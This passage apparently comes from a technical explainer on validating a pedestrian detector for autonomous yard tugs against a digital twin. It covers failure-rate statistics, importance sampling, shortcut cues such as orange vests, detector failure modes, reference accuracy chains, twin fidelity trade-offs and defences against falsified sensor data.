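According to *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), it takes 29 trials without a miss to support a miss rate below 1 in 10, 299 for 1 in 100, and 2,995 for 1 in 1,000. With a single miss, the last figure rises to about 4,740.

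If 200 people a day cross in front of the tugs, a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 means one missed person every five days. To show that misses occur less than once in ten years, the operator would need about 30 years of crossings without a miss.

The trials must also be independent. If 3,000 pictures show 30 people for 100 frames each, they are closer to 30 trials than to 3,000, and the limit is about 1 in 10. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows how to calculate the least confidence an assessor should have in a claimed failure rate, given what they already know and the possibility that the tests are correlated.

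The 3/*n* rule is also common in medicine. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* pairs it with the question of how thoroughly researchers looked for the events they did not find, which matters here too. If the reference exposes only half of the detector's misses, 3,000 comparisons without a mismatch put an upper limit of 1 in 500 on the miss rate. No number of comparisons can set a limit if the reference misses everything the detector misses.

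Testers can simulate rare conditions more often than they really occur. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes *importance sampling*, in which testers choose more scenes where they expect failures and then weight the results to match how often those scenes really occur. Suppose low sun affects 1% of real scenes but half of 3,000 simulated ones. Each low-sun result has a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, and every other result has a weight of 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98. If the detector misses 30 people, all in low sun, the estimated miss rate is 30 × 0.02 / 3,000, or 1 in 5,000. An ordinary sample of 3,000 scenes would contain only about 30 with low sun and probably no misses.

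A poor choice of scenes makes the estimate less certain. If the detector's weakness is people carrying boards in ordinary light, the operator has halved the number of tests that could reveal it, and each miss they find counts almost double in the estimate. The result also applies to the real yard only to the extent that the simulation matches it.

All these limits hold only for conditions like those tested. Srivastava proposes recording, for every piece of evidence, an expiry date, the exact configuration it applies to, and what it depends on. A new camera lens would then invalidate the detection trials but not the survey of the kerbs. Nobody has yet tested whether this scheme leads to better decisions, but a record like this would stop the operator from applying results from last summer's trials to new software running in snow.

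### The right output for the wrong reason

Almost everyone in the yard wears an orange vest, so a detector that had learned to find vests would produce nearly the same list as one that had learned to find people. The monitor might find no mismatch until a tagged worker crossed the lane in a dark coat.

Research on image recognition makes this a realistic worry. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) recounts how neural networks use cues that accompany the right answer in their training data without causing it, and how detectors can fail when researchers move an object into an unusual scene.

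Recordings from the yard may not reveal which cue the detector uses. People without vests are mostly visitors, who may also stand in different places and carry different things, so a low recall for them has several possible explanations. In a simulated copy, the operator can change one thing at a time. Suppose the operator renders 100 scenes in three versions:

| Version | Scenes in which the detector reports a person |
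|---|---|
| worker in an orange vest | 98 |
| same worker and pose, no vest | 61 |
| vest on a post, no worker | 40 |

The first two versions differ only in the vest, so the vest accounts for the drop from 98 to 61. The third shows that a vest alone is often sufficient. This experiment on the detector provides evidence unavailable from passive comparison with the twin.

*ContextShift* (2026) applies the same principle to backgrounds, changing an object's surroundings but not the object. It also distinguishes between two effects an unusual background may have on the detector, which may propose fewer candidate boxes or propose them with less confidence. Lowering the confidence threshold could help with the second problem but not the first.

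Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, look inside two common types of detector and identify five ways to miss an object:

- No candidate box covers it.
- A candidate box covers it, but a later adjustment moves the box away.
- The classifier assigns it to another class.
- The classifier treats it as background.
- A badly placed box with a higher confidence suppresses a good one.

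The resulting errors can look alike from outside but need different repairs. For example, the team found that badly placed boxes usually occurred because the classifier failed, not the part that positions boxes. The causes also differed between standard photo collections and images from robots, so the operator should diagnose missed detections with images from the yard.

A monitor can use internal signals during operation too. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, 2026) compares a detector's internal features with those of a separate vision model and rejects images where they diverge. On a standard photo collection, this raised recall for people in the accepted images from 64.3% to 84.5%, at a false-positive rate of 5%. The detector still missed 15.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted.

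If the list is right, the reason doesn't matter until the operator wants to know what will happen after a change in the yard, such as a switch to yellow vests. Varying the scene can answer this only for the cues that someone thinks to vary, and the operator should repeat some of the tests with real people.

### Where the checking can stop

The operator checks the list against the reference, the reference against a satellite receiver, and the receiver against surveyed steel pins. Someone could then ask how the operator knows where the pins are, and could ask the same question about every further check.

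Eckhart, Ekelhart and colleagues (2023), in *Security-Enhancing Digital Twins*, take up a similar problem from earlier work on simulation. Engineers can compare a twin only with the real system as they perceive it, and their perception is incomplete and may be wrong. The proposed solution is to measure the twin's fidelity against a *referent*, an explicit description of what people know about the real system. This gives everyone the same standard, but the referent can still contain errors.

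For measurements such as position, the endless chain is less of a problem than it seems. Suppose the reference is accurate to 0.2 metres and each further instrument is ten times as accurate as the one it checks. Even if the chain never ended and every error pointed the same way, the total would be

0.2 + 0.02 + 0.002 + … = 0.222… metres.

After two or three steps, the remaining doubt about the measurement is too small to affect whether a tug stops in time, so the operator needs no further steps.

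This calculation fails if an instrument is less accurate than its specification or if two instruments share a mistake, such as a wrong base-station coordinate. The operator can bypass much of the chain by measuring the distance from a stationary tug to a colleague with a tape and comparing it with the distance the tug calculates from the list. Braking depends on this distance, which is still correct if the map places both the tug and the person half a metre too far north. A colleague can also stand in the lane to check whether the system reports a person at all.

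Each yard needs its own physical check. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* warns that an error in one environment can spread to every certification based on it. The paper concerns learned world models, but the same is true of other shared references. If ten yards certify their detectors with one supplier's twin, a single mistake in the twin could undermine all ten certificates.

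### When more detail makes a twin less useful

A more detailed twin takes longer to run. In *Multi-Fidelity Digital Twins*, Arrieta (2021) replaced the virtual radar in a simulated test of a driverless car with a short program that read the other vehicle's true position. The 52-second scenario then took 23 seconds to run instead of 239, and the car followed almost the same path. In a day of computing, the detailed twin could run 361 tests of this length and the simple one 3,719. If the tests were independent and all succeeded, the 3/*n* rule would give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 120 with the detailed twin and 1 in 1,240 with the simple one.

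In the simple version, the radar is always right. That may be adequate for testing lane-keeping, but it can't reveal when the radar would miss an obstacle. Arrieta tested only one scenario with one other vehicle, so the close match may not hold in heavier traffic. The proposal is to keep several versions of a twin and choose one to suit each test's purpose. The yard's operator could run thousands of tests with the simple version and repeat the near-collisions with the detailed one.

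Detail also introduces errors, because every added item needs up-to-date data. Suppose the yard's twin includes 400 pallets, forklifts move each one three times a day, and the warehouse software fails to record 1% of the moves. The twin gains up to 12 wrong pallet positions a day. As with an outdated container, the monitor may leave a visible worker unchecked. A twin that contains only the marked storage areas avoids these errors, although it can't calculate exactly what each pallet hides. Eckhart and colleagues make a similar point about detecting cyberattacks, where a less detailed twin may be more robust and have fewer synchronization errors.

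### Falsified data

The errors described so far were accidental. An attacker could also send false tag messages that place every worker beside the far fence. A working detector would expose this as soon as someone entered the lane. But if the attacker fed matching recordings of an empty lane to both the detector and the reference, the two would agree. Stanford Law School's article lists other targets, including the data that engineers use to build a learned environment and the simulations they use for certification.

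Addington (2026), in *From IT Security to Reality Risk*, explains that ordinary security checks can miss such attacks because a reading can be false even when the server is running, the data are encrypted and the user has permission. For example, a slightly altered temperature reading could make a twin send medicines to cold storage unnecessarily.

Addington proposes to protect readings with a *hash*, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. For a reading *O* at time *t*, the system calculates

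*H*ₜ = SHA-256(*O*ₜ ∥ sensor ID),  *L*ₜ = SHA-256(*H*ₜ ∥ *H*ₜ₋₁),

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function and ∥ joins two pieces of data. If someone later changes a worker's recorded distance from 12 to 21 metres, the new hash no longer matches the stored one.

The formula contains no secret, so an attacker who can also change the stored hashes can calculate new ones that match. The sensor should therefore sign each reading with a secret key, and a separate computer should store the results. The formula should also include the previous link, *L*ₜ₋₁, in each link *L*ₜ. Changing one reading would then affect every later link instead of only two. Addington's simulation measured how often approval rules blocked legitimate actions, so it provides no evidence of how well the hashes stop a real attack.

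Hashes and signatures can't reveal a reading that was false from the start. If a vest is hanging on a fence post, the tag in it still sends a correctly signed message about a worker who isn't there. The operator can guard against this, and against replayed recordings, with surprise checks, such as having a colleague walk through the lane at a random time. If neither the list nor the reference shows the colleague, something is wrong even though the two agree.

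### What better engineering can change

It helps to ask which of these limits would remain if the operator had perfect ground truth instead of a reference.

| Limit | Would perfect ground truth remove it? | What engineering can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| missing categories | yes | check for occupied space, which covers more kinds of object |
| endless checks | yes | make the remaining error too small to matter |
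| falsified reference data | yes | make tampering harder and easier to notice |
| finite evidence | no | run more trials under more varied conditions |
| right output, wrong reason | no | change the scene and see how the detector responds |

The first three limits arise because the operator compares one description of the yard with another. More cameras and better software can reduce the errors that both descriptions share, but the comparison cannot detect them. The last two limits would affect any test that judges a detector by its past outputs, however good the reference was. The operator can avoid excess detail by leaving out what the twin's purpose doesn't require.
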